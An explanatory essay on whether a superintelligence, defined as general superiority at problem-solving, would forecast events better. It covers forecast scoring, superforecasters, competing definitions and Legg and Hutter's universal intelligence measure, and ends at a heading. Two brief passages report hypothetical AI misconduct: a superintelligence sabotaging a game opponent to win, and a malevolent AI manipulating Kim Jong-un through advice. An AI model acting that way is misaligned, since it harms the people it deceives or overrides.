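# Superintelligence defined as general problem-solving superiority, and whether it would forecast better

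## The claim, and how forecasts are scored

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting how proteins fold, and may do it far better than any person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can learn to do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a capable human. Writers mostly agree that a superintelligence must excel across a broad range of tasks, but they disagree about how much better than humans it must be, and which humans to compare it with.

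If a superintelligence is defined as a machine that is better than we are at solving problems in general, people often conclude that it should also foresee the disasters, shortages and wars that we miss. This step is easy to take without noticing, because forecasting looks like one more hard problem. No superintelligence exists to test, but researchers have measured things that bear on most parts of the reasoning.

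### Who makes the claim

The boldest version comes from Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Son (2023), in *CEO Message*, expected AI to reach at least 10,000 times the sum of human intelligence within a few decades, and thought it could then solve problems that people "could never hope to deal with". He expected that AI connected to thermometers, traffic lights and other sensors would detect disasters and warn people early enough to evacuate safely. Shin (2023), in *Billionaire VC Masayoshi Son says ChatGPT moves him to tears*, reported that a month earlier Son had shown shareholders a slide titled "Society without stoppage from natural disasters". Quartz reported that by 2024 he had added wars and even a meteor strike to the list of things superintelligence would help with. Son has AI investments to promote, so his claims should be discounted somewhat. Much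 of what he describes is also detection, which is easier than forecasting because the event has already begun, as when a sensor picks up a flood wave upstream.

A more careful version came from *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit. It announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model that searched for news articles, listed reasons for and against an event, weighed them and gave a probability. On 177 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the bot was 87.7% accurate, give or take 1.4 points, which tied it with the site's crowd of human forecasters at 87.0%. The paper called this "superhuman" because crowds beat most individuals, so a bot that matches a crowd does too. The team hoped such bots would help policymakers see risks coming, but acknowledged that FiveThirtyNine did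 poorly on very recent events and had no information on matters that neither its training data nor any article covered. The bot is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how widely uses of "superhuman" vary, from matching a group of hobbyists and experts to forecasting so well that natural disasters no longer interrupt society.

In *Fear of an A.I. Pundit* (2023), the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat doubted that a superintelligence would find it much easier to predict the future. He pictured a machine that gives the odds of a dictator's fall and also names the plot, the month and the conspirators. He compared this to "psychohistory", the science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels that lets its inventor guide later generations through the collapse of a galactic empire. People who fear AI also rely on the idea. Douthat cites a scenario by the blogger Scott Alexander in which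 a malevolent AI wins over Kim Jong-un with political and military advice that always works out. Douthat guessed that intelligence of any kind has diminishing returns for prediction.

### The argument in four premises

Laid out in full, the inference needs four premises:

1. The system outperforms humans on nearly all problems.
2. Forecasting is one of those problems.
3. Human forecasts fall well short of the best possible forecasts.
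4. Better forecasts would be usable, and people would use them.

The first two imply only that the machine forecasts better than we do, and the difference may be slight. The third is needed to show that it forecasts much better, and without the fourth the improvement changes nothing outside the machine.

Most people who write about superintelligence assume its general superiority or expect it to arrive. Rafizadeh (2026), in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, is typical. He reports that many researchers think AI able to redesign itself could soon surpass top human performance across most intellectual domains. But a system could surpass us across most domains, including mathematics, chemistry, law and programming, and still be no better than us at predicting elections.

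Some authors close that gap by treating prediction as part of intelligence. Jakub Growiec's essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026) includes "predicting future events better" in its opening description of a superintelligence, next to thinking faster and planning better. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala argues that an agent that achieves its goals must learn to predict which of its actions will bring about what it wants, so a better agent is a better predictor. This seems right, but these predictions are about the consequences of the agent's own actions, often in settings where it can try things and see what happens. Skill at making them doesn't obviously carry over to questions like whether a government on another continent will fall by June.

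The size of the advantage depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. Chess turned out to have a lot of it. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow until they swamp the forecast, offer diminishing returns to intelligence, although a superintelligence might still predict their statistics better than we do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that trained humans are already close to the limit in geopolitical forecasting, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform them, particularly when the humans work in teams. Alexander quotes this in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), and although he generally disagrees with the pair, he admits that he has found no decisive refutation.

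Sotala replies to arguments of this kind that the existence of a limit on prediction doesn't mean humans are anywhere near it, and I think most readers will agree that he is correct. He also reproduces a 1992 list by the researcher Shanteau that sorts professions by how well their experts perform, with weather forecasters among the good performers and intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among the bad. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right. Weak human performance elsewhere may therefore come from thin feedback, which would leave plenty of room for improvement, or from a subject that nobody could predict well, and the list isn't enough to determine which.

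The last premise gets the least attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that knowing is different from doing. Google Maps can predict how long a commute will take, but it cannot clear the traffic. People may also ignore a forecast. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems for the odds of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers, a cause his own movement has put money and effort into. The systems gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question lay outside what such systems do well, then noticed that he had rejected them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his worldview. He may have been right to reject them, but it is hard for anyone, including the user, to tell whether a user has good reason to distrust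 a forecast or is being stubborn.

### Probabilities, base rates and calibration

To judge which of two forecasters is better, we need forecasts that we can score against what happens. "Tensions may escalate" is too vague to score because it is compatible with any outcome. A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a clearly defined event with a deadline, such as a 0.3 chance that a given port closes for at least a week before the end of March.

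A forecaster can sensibly start with the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened. If storms or strikes have closed the port in three of the last thirty winters, 0.1 is a reasonable first guess, and news about this winter moves it up or down. Researchers now prompt language models to do the same. The prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) instructs the model to look for classes of similar events and base its first estimate on how often they occurred.

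Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 0.7, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because the outcome of a single 0.7 forecast is very little evidence, whether or not the event happens.

Calibration alone is also not enough. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 0.3 every day and is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Forecaster B says 0.9 on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. On the other 80 days B says 0.15, and it rains on 12. B is also perfectly calibrated, but far more useful, because B's forecasts have resolution, which A's lack. This means that B gives higher probabilities, on average, for days when it rains than for days when it doesn't.

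### The Brier score and the skill score

The Brier score measures both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all events, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain of the wrong answer scores 1.

Suppose a forecaster gives two events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and only the first happens. The first forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, for a mean of 0.185. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so this forecaster did slightly better than that. Nearly all of the error came from the second forecast.

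A skill score gives the percentage by which a forecaster's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. Against the coin, 0.185 is an improvement of 26%. The percentage depends heavily on the baseline, so a skill score reported without its baseline is close to meaningless. In the rain example, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.12. Against the coin, A has a skill of 16% despite knowing only the base rate, and B has 52%. Against the base rate, A has no skill and B has about 43%.

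Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. Suppose that, on all the information obtainable at the time, the probability of an event is p, and a forecaster says q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's own error. It is zero when q equals p, so forecasters do best on average by reporting their honest best estimate rather than exaggerating. The second term doesn't depend on q, so even a flawless forecaster expects to score 0.21 when p is 0.7. This term is the irreducible uncertainty, the part of the error that no forecaster could remove with the information obtainable at the time. Headroom in forecasting is whatever human error remains above it. However, p is known only in cases such as dice rolls and textbook problems.

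Yudkowsky and Soares, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, describe another scoring rule, which developers use to train AI. It is the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. For everyday questions it tends to rank forecasters much as the Brier score does, but the two rules differ on rare disasters. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a chance of one in a thousand, another gives it one in a million, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.999998, which are practically the same. Their logarithmic scores (using natural logarithms) are about −6.9 and −13.8, so the second forecaster's penalty is twice as large.

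The Center for AI Safety's announcement used the percentage of correct forecasts, which is the least informative of these measures. Alexander points out that anyone can be right 100% of the time about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. FiveThirtyNine's 87.7% is informative only because the human crowd answered the same 177 questions.

### Prediction markets and superforecasters

A machine's score therefore needs a human score to compare it with, and most human scores come from two sources. One is the prediction market, which *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes as a place where people buy and sell shares in future outcomes. If a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance near 30%. However, the price's value as a forecast depends on the contract's wording. Astral Codex Ten warns of traders who exploit fine print that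 differs from what everyone took the question to mean.

The other source is the superforecaster, a person with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s, and reported in 2005 that they had barely beaten "dart-throwing chimps". Tetlock then looked for better forecasters through the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, which *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) dates to 2010. The US government funded the tournament, in which teams competed to find the best ways to elicit and combine probability judgments about geopolitical events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, scored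 them over a year of questions and called roughly the top 2% superforecasters. These people then had to repeat their performance on new questions, which matters because some of the thousands would have done very well in the first year by luck.

Douthat borrows an example from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book on superforecasting. Early in the Syrian civil war, an average pundit might have put the chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose power within six months at 40%, while superforecasters put it below 25%. Assad stayed in power, so the pundit's Brier score is 0.16 and the superforecasters' is below 0.0625. Douthat notes that this one outcome doesn't prove the superforecasters right, since Assad may have beaten the odds. Their reputation rests on their average score over many such questions.

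The meaning of "superforecaster" has since broadened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in recent AI research "superforecaster level" often means the combined forecast of several experts, and does not mean a prophet who gets everything right. A combined forecast is usually harder to beat than a single person's, so it matters which of the two a machine has matched.

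Harford gives figures from ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and machine forecasts by Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute. On its index, an infallible oracle would score 100 and a forecaster who always says 50-50 would score 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, which the best specialized AI systems have now about reached, and ordinary people average 62.8. Harford illustrates the 68.9 with a forecaster who gives a 68.9% chance to each event on a list that all happen and 31.1% to each on a list that all fail to happen. That forecaster's Brier score would be about 0.097, and the equivalent for ordinary people would be about 0.138. Superforecasters are well ahead of ordinary people and far short of the oracle, but the gap to 100 overstates how much they could improve, because some uncertainty is irreducible and the oracle faces none. The best possible forecaster would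 score somewhere between 68.9 and 100, and the index does not show where.

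## Definitions that compare machines with people

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how well a machine must forecast to qualify. Some require forecasts about as good as anything could make, some require only slightly better forecasts than one good human's, and some require no forecasting ability at all. Nearly all of them compare the machine with people, and the comparison has four parts: the people the machine must beat (the comparator), the range of tasks, the margin of victory, and the time and resources each side may use. Authors tend to specify one or two of these carefully and leave the rest to words like "greatly" and "virtually".

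### From Good's machine to the 2025 Statement

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote the definition that most later ones resemble. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) called a machine ultraintelligent if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with the cleverest person at each intellectual activity, without exception. Good relied on the word "all" to argue that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than we can, and those could design better ones still.

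The argument about forecasting has the same form. Forecasting is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine must far surpass us at it. The argument is valid, but its conclusion follows directly from the definition and adds no information about the world. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what is possible, no machine can far surpass them, so none could be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, whatever it achieved elsewhere.

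In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) loosened the required range of abilities, defining a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. He left open whether such an intellect runs on a computer or living tissue, and whether it is conscious. In August of that year, Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, had written "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter than". The FAQ's wording is easier to test because we can score performance. Both versions say "practically every field", so a superintelligence could be weak in a few fields, possibly including election forecasting.

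His best-known wording comes from a later book, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). As Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This version doesn't mention the best brains, and read literally the comparator could be an average person, which he surely didn't intend. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another passage from the book, in which superintelligences outperform "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". That passage does specify the best minds, but "many" domains is a good deal weaker than "virtually all". Bostrom also describes a later stage, strong superintelligence, at which a system vastly exceeds the combined intellectual powers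 of contemporary humanity, so the comparator within one book ranges from humans in general to all of them together.

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, grades a machine separately in each domain:

- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
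- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: impossible to improve on.

One definition requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. It covers as wide a range of tasks as Good's definition, but does not require a large lead over humans where one is impossible.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) ranks AI systems by percentile against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who can write English. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th. A Level 5, or Superhuman, system outperforms 100% of humans by any margin, and a general system at that level is an artificial superintelligence. The system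 must reach the level on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably short of 100%. They mention high-quality prediction from large volumes of data, which they call an "oracular" ability, among the non-human skills that a superintelligence might have, but their scheme doesn't require it.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays an objection from the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the levels treat every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This would help with the question of forecasting, since a very general system could still lack that skill.

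The definition of superintelligence with the most signatures behind it is also one of the loosest. On October 22, 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. The statement describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but this description appears in a paragraph of context above the call, and the call itself doesn't define "superintelligence". "All humans" is also ambiguous. It could mean each person individually or everyone working together, and a machine could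 easily meet the first standard without meeting the second.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity in *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind paper. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in a tenth of the time or less. The experts get the technology of 2010. This keeps the human standard from rising as people's tools improve. It also rules out the extreme case, in which the experts first build a superintelligence and then let it do the task, because no group could do that in ten years starting from 2010.

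| Definition | Comparator | Range of tasks | Margin | Time and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Not stated |
| Arbital | All humans | All cognitive domains | Significant, unless already optimal | Not stated |
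| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Every human | Most cognitive tasks | Any lead | Tools left open |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better, and at least 10 times faster | Ten years, 2010 technology |

The loosest part of the definition is the range of tasks it covers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that, in definitions of AGI, good performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim usually chooses the set. They can also enlarge or narrow it afterwards. A company whose system forecast wars no better than a newspaper columnist could still claim superintelligence by treating war as one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

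### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that they can split up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. The three are initially good at different things, but Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually develop the technology to build the others.

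Wilks sees no reason why much greater speed should produce better thinking, since fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. His objection is weaker against a fast copy of a whole human mind, which could spend its extra time doing research, but it still matters for forecasting. Suppose a mind no better than a good analyst's runs a thousand times faster, and someone asks it at noon whether a government will fall by Friday. By one o'clock it has had the equivalent of about six weeks to read old cases and check its reasoning. It should beat an analyst who also had an hour, but its advantage over an analyst who started six weeks ago is much smaller and consists mostly of having today's news from the start. Extra speed also cannot make the prime minister reach a pending decision any sooner.

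A collective superintelligence can average many separate forecasts so that their errors partly cancel, but only to the extent that the errors differ. A million copies of one system that have all read the same articles will tend to make the same mistake. A quality superintelligence might notice patterns in the evidence that people miss, so the strong claims about forecasting seem to refer to this form. It is also the hardest form to reason about, because we would have to guess whether such patterns exist.

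### A chess program and a game of tic-tac-toe

Chess programs are not superintelligent under any of these definitions. Stockfish beats every human player, and Morris and colleagues put it at Level 5, but as narrow AI. Bostrom says much the same of calculators, and of bats, which interpret sonar better than we do. A chess program meets the strictest requirements anyone has proposed for whom a system must outperform and by how much, and fails only because its range of tasks is too narrow. A program that only predicts the weather would fail for the same reason, even if it beat every meteorologist. Its success would show that there had been room to improve weather forecasts, but would not be evidence that the improvement required general intelligence.

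Tic-tac-toe is so small a game that a patient child can learn to play it perfectly, and two perfect players always draw, so no machine can far surpass the child. If tic-tac-toe counts as an intellectual activity, Good's definition, read literally, makes an ultraintelligent machine impossible. A definition that demands a large lead on every task therefore needs an exception for tasks where no such lead is possible.

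Authors have made this exception in different ways. Bostrom's "practically every field" and "domains of interest" let us ignore tic-tac-toe. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) requires a system to outperform a human in at least one game, never be outperformed in any other, and never use a strategy that human experts judge below average. A machine that draws every game of tic-tac-toe can satisfy this, but so, in principle, can one that is ahead of us in a single game and level in all the others. Arbital's definition is stricter, because it requires the machine to play optimally wherever it doesn't have a significant lead. The entry adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a game against a real opponent might sabotage the opponent, since the real world offers more options than the nine squares.

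Some forecasting questions are like tic-tac-toe, which ordinary people can learn to play perfectly. The best forecast for rolling a six on a fair die is one in six, and a schoolchild and a superintelligence would both give it. (A machine allowed to load the die could do better, but it would no longer be just forecasting.) If nearly all questions about elections and wars were like this, an optimal forecaster could look unimpressive because it would only tie with good human forecasters. We can prove a tic-tac-toe strategy optimal by checking every possible game, but we have no such check for election forecasts. If a machine tied with the best humans, we couldn't tell from that alone whether better forecasts were possible.

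### Companies, and teams with tools

A large company can design an airliner, which no individual can, but Bostrom said in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because neither is an intellect and both do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can try to stop the thief, but no faster than anyone else could. Any extra intelligence the company applies to shoplifting went into its procedures months or years earlier.

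The collective form reopens the question because it includes systems made of many minds. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's condition that the system's overall performance must vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system". Today's companies and sciences are presumably current cognitive systems themselves, so they can't meet that condition. In forecasting, too, organizations are more useful as a standard of comparison for superintelligence than as candidates for it. A national weather service easily outpredicts 100% of people working without its data and models, and has long done so. Few people would be impressed by a machine that only did the same.

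A machine that beats every individual but loses to a good team with software passes Good's test, Bostrom's 1998 test and Level 5, if the individuals have no tools. It fails Genewein and colleagues' test, unless the team needed technology from after 2010 to win. It also fails the test in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which reserves "superintelligence" for feats beyond any human or even any collection of humans. Under the 2025 Statement, the result depends on how we read "all humans".

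Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and think the answer may depend on the task. For example, it might make sense to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern driver assistance, since the car would replace that driver. By the same reasoning, a forecasting machine should be compared with a forecaster who has search engines, databases and statistical models. But if the forecaster's tools include the machine itself, the machine can never outperform the forecaster, who can always copy its answer.

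Genewein and colleagues consider a definition under which a system is superintelligent once it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. They reject it for their purposes, partly because it might be much harder to meet. Its advantage for forecasting is that we could test it by letting people revise the machine's forecasts, scoring both versions over several hundred questions, and seeing whether the revisions helped.

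### The AI models of late 2026

Current AI models have done things no human had managed. Genewein and colleagues' list of results from 2026 includes a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. A model that proves something nobody could prove outperforms 100% of humans at that task, and these tasks were neither small nor artificial.

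The models still don't meet the definitions because they don't outperform people across a wide enough range of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who doubt that any single scale can rank minds, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and occasionally to make mistakes that few people would. They add that such mistakes don't by themselves show that an AI lacks outstanding general intelligence. That seems fair, since people have blind spots too. But it leaves unclear how many exceptions "virtually all" allows, because any particular failure might be one of them.

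Forecasting is an example of how uneven AI abilities are. In the ForecastBench figures that Harford reports, the best specialized systems roughly match a typical superforecaster, which is far short of doing what no human can. We shouldn't read too much into the contrast with theorem proving, because the systems involved are not all the same and the tasks differ. Irreducible uncertainty limits how much better a forecaster can get, but it doesn't limit a mathematician in the same way, because a proof is right or wrong and a computer can check it. A large lead in mathematics may therefore shrink to a small one in forecasting, even if the underlying ability carries over completely.

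### How good a forecaster each definition requires

The median person sets a low bar for forecasting world events, and the best AI systems have already cleared it. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as median human performance on most cognitive tasks, but nobody seriously proposes the median person as the comparator for superintelligence.

Good's definition, Bostrom's 1998 definition and Level 5 all compare the machine with the best individual, who for world events would be the best superforecaster. Superforecasters were roughly the top 2% of Tetlock's volunteers, so a typical one sits near the 99th percentile, about where Exceptional begins. Level 5 requires beating the best of them, who is hard to identify because luck affects scores. If people answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, about one in a thousand will get all ten right. The top score in a big, short tournament therefore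 partly reflects luck, so the machine has to be compared with whoever has the most skill over hundreds of questions.

In weather forecasting, the best individual is a meteorologist, who would be easy to beat without satellites, a network of measuring stations and a computer model. With those tools, the comparator is in effect the national weather service. A median person with a phone can also read out the service's forecast, so once we allow tools, the three bars nearly merge for tomorrow's rain, though they stay far apart for a coup. We also have to decide what data the machine gets. It would probably lose to the service without the observations, however intelligent it was. If it had them, the comparison would test which makes better use of the same measurements.

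Genewein and colleagues' comparison with a team of experts working for ten years is awkward to apply to forecasting. The experts can't spend ten years on a question that closes in March, so they would have to spend that time beforehand, building models and archives for questions of that type. The limit to 2010 technology would also make the weather test too easy, because the machine would be compared with a service using old computers and models. And nobody has had tens of thousands of experts work on one geopolitical question, so we don't know how well they would do.

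Arbital gives the most exact requirement for forecasts. A superintelligence need not know everything, but its estimates should be efficient relative to every human and every human group, which means that no person or group can predict the direction of its errors. It may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but if you expect it to guess 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light, it has already taken that into account. Arbital compares this to the stock market, where nobody without private information can reliably predict that Microsoft's shares will rise by 20% in the next six months.

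We can work out what this implies for Brier scores. Let m be the machine's probability for an event and h the best human group's, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Efficiency means that once we know m, learning h gives no reason to move away from m, so the average of x, given both forecasts, is m. The humans' expected Brier score then splits into two parts:

E(h − x)² = E(m − x)² + E(h − m)².

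The cross term vanishes because the machine's errors average out to zero whatever the humans forecast. The machine's lead is therefore E(h − m)², the average squared disagreement between the two. If they differ by 0.1 on every question, the lead is 0.01. In the ForecastBench figures, typical superforecasters lead ordinary people by about 0.041. An efficient machine would have to disagree with the best human group by about 0.2 on a typical question to lead it by that much.

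Efficiency doesn't guarantee a large lead, because an efficient machine will mostly agree with the best human group if that group is already close to the limit. Efficiency also depends on what information each side has. A minister who has privately decided to resign tomorrow can forecast the resignation better than any machine without access to that decision, which is why the Microsoft comparison excludes private information. Many of the questions governments most want answered depend on such secrets, and a definition that ignores who holds them would fail a machine for lacking access to them.

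## Definitions that measure problem-solving across all environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to a fly as well as to a learning program. IQ would not work because it only ranks people against each other. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as a formula. According to Sotala, Bostrom compares his own definition with this one in a footnote. The formula gives an exact meaning to being better at solving problems in general, and the theory behind it includes an ideal forecaster whose errors have a proven limit.

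### Universal intelligence

In this framework, an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess.

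The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe. The terms are:

- V(π, μ), the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale where no environment pays out more than 1.
- K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
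- 2^(−K(μ)), the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of program.

Random environments count too. A program can describe a fair coin because it only has to give the probabilities, not the flips.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and continues with 58.

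Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them.

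Even AIXI wins the coin game only half the time if the coins are fair. It is also best only on average. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, point out that a more specialized algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, although AIXI eventually does better as the tests become broader. So the most intelligent agent in this sense could still lose to a dedicated weather program at forecasting rain.

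The scale has no threshold for superintelligence. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score, and wondered whether we would do much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for processing input from our own senses. Genewein and colleagues require only that a superintelligence score significantly higher than a human-level system, and they don't calculate either score.

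### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y, and their shortest descriptions take 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in X and 0.2 in Y, while agent B earns 0.7 and 0.9. A scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119 and B scores 0.116, so A counts as slightly more intelligent. But the length of a description depends on the programming language it is written in, and in a language where X takes 5 bits and Y takes 3, B scores much higher than A.

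| | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.116 |
| Language with the lengths swapped | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.053 | 0.134 |

Choosing a language means choosing what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. Two bits were enough to reverse the ranking here, and a 10-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to about 1,000.

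Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change in this way. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any behavior a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores as close as we like to the maximum on some reference machine. To make doing nothing score well, they choose a machine on which one particular environment has a very short program. This environment acts normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives no reward ever again once the agent does something. It has so much weight that doing nothing becomes almost the best policy. An AIXI built for one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related point that, with the right machine, any single environment we choose can determine an agent's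 score almost completely. Someone could therefore choose a machine on which election forecasting largely determines the score, or one on which it barely affects it.

The usual reply is that these machines are contrived and we should use a simple, natural one. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness tested agents on programs sampled at random from a very simple language called BF. Minor changes to the language left the results qualitatively the same. This is encouraging, but it covers only one machine and close variants of it.

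Nobody has found a good definition of a "natural" machine either. We could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter note that choosing the standard raises the same problem. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still listed the choice of machine as something that may matter in practice.

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, two agents could have nearly the same score while one was much better at forecasting coups. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A description of world politics would surely need far more than 100 bits.

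Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to too little exploration. An agent that expects any action to lead to disaster never acts, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Adding exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends it. But the agent may then have to try actions that it knows are probably harmful or dangerous, and improving the agent this way doesn't make the score any less arbitrary.

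Pure prediction mostly avoids this problem. A weather forecaster learns whether it rained whatever the forecast was, so a bad starting assumption can't prevent the forecaster from seeing evidence against it. Leike and Hutter confirm that, for prediction, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the ideal predictor succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine. The constant can be large, though, so the choice may still matter to someone with only thirty years of records.

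### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

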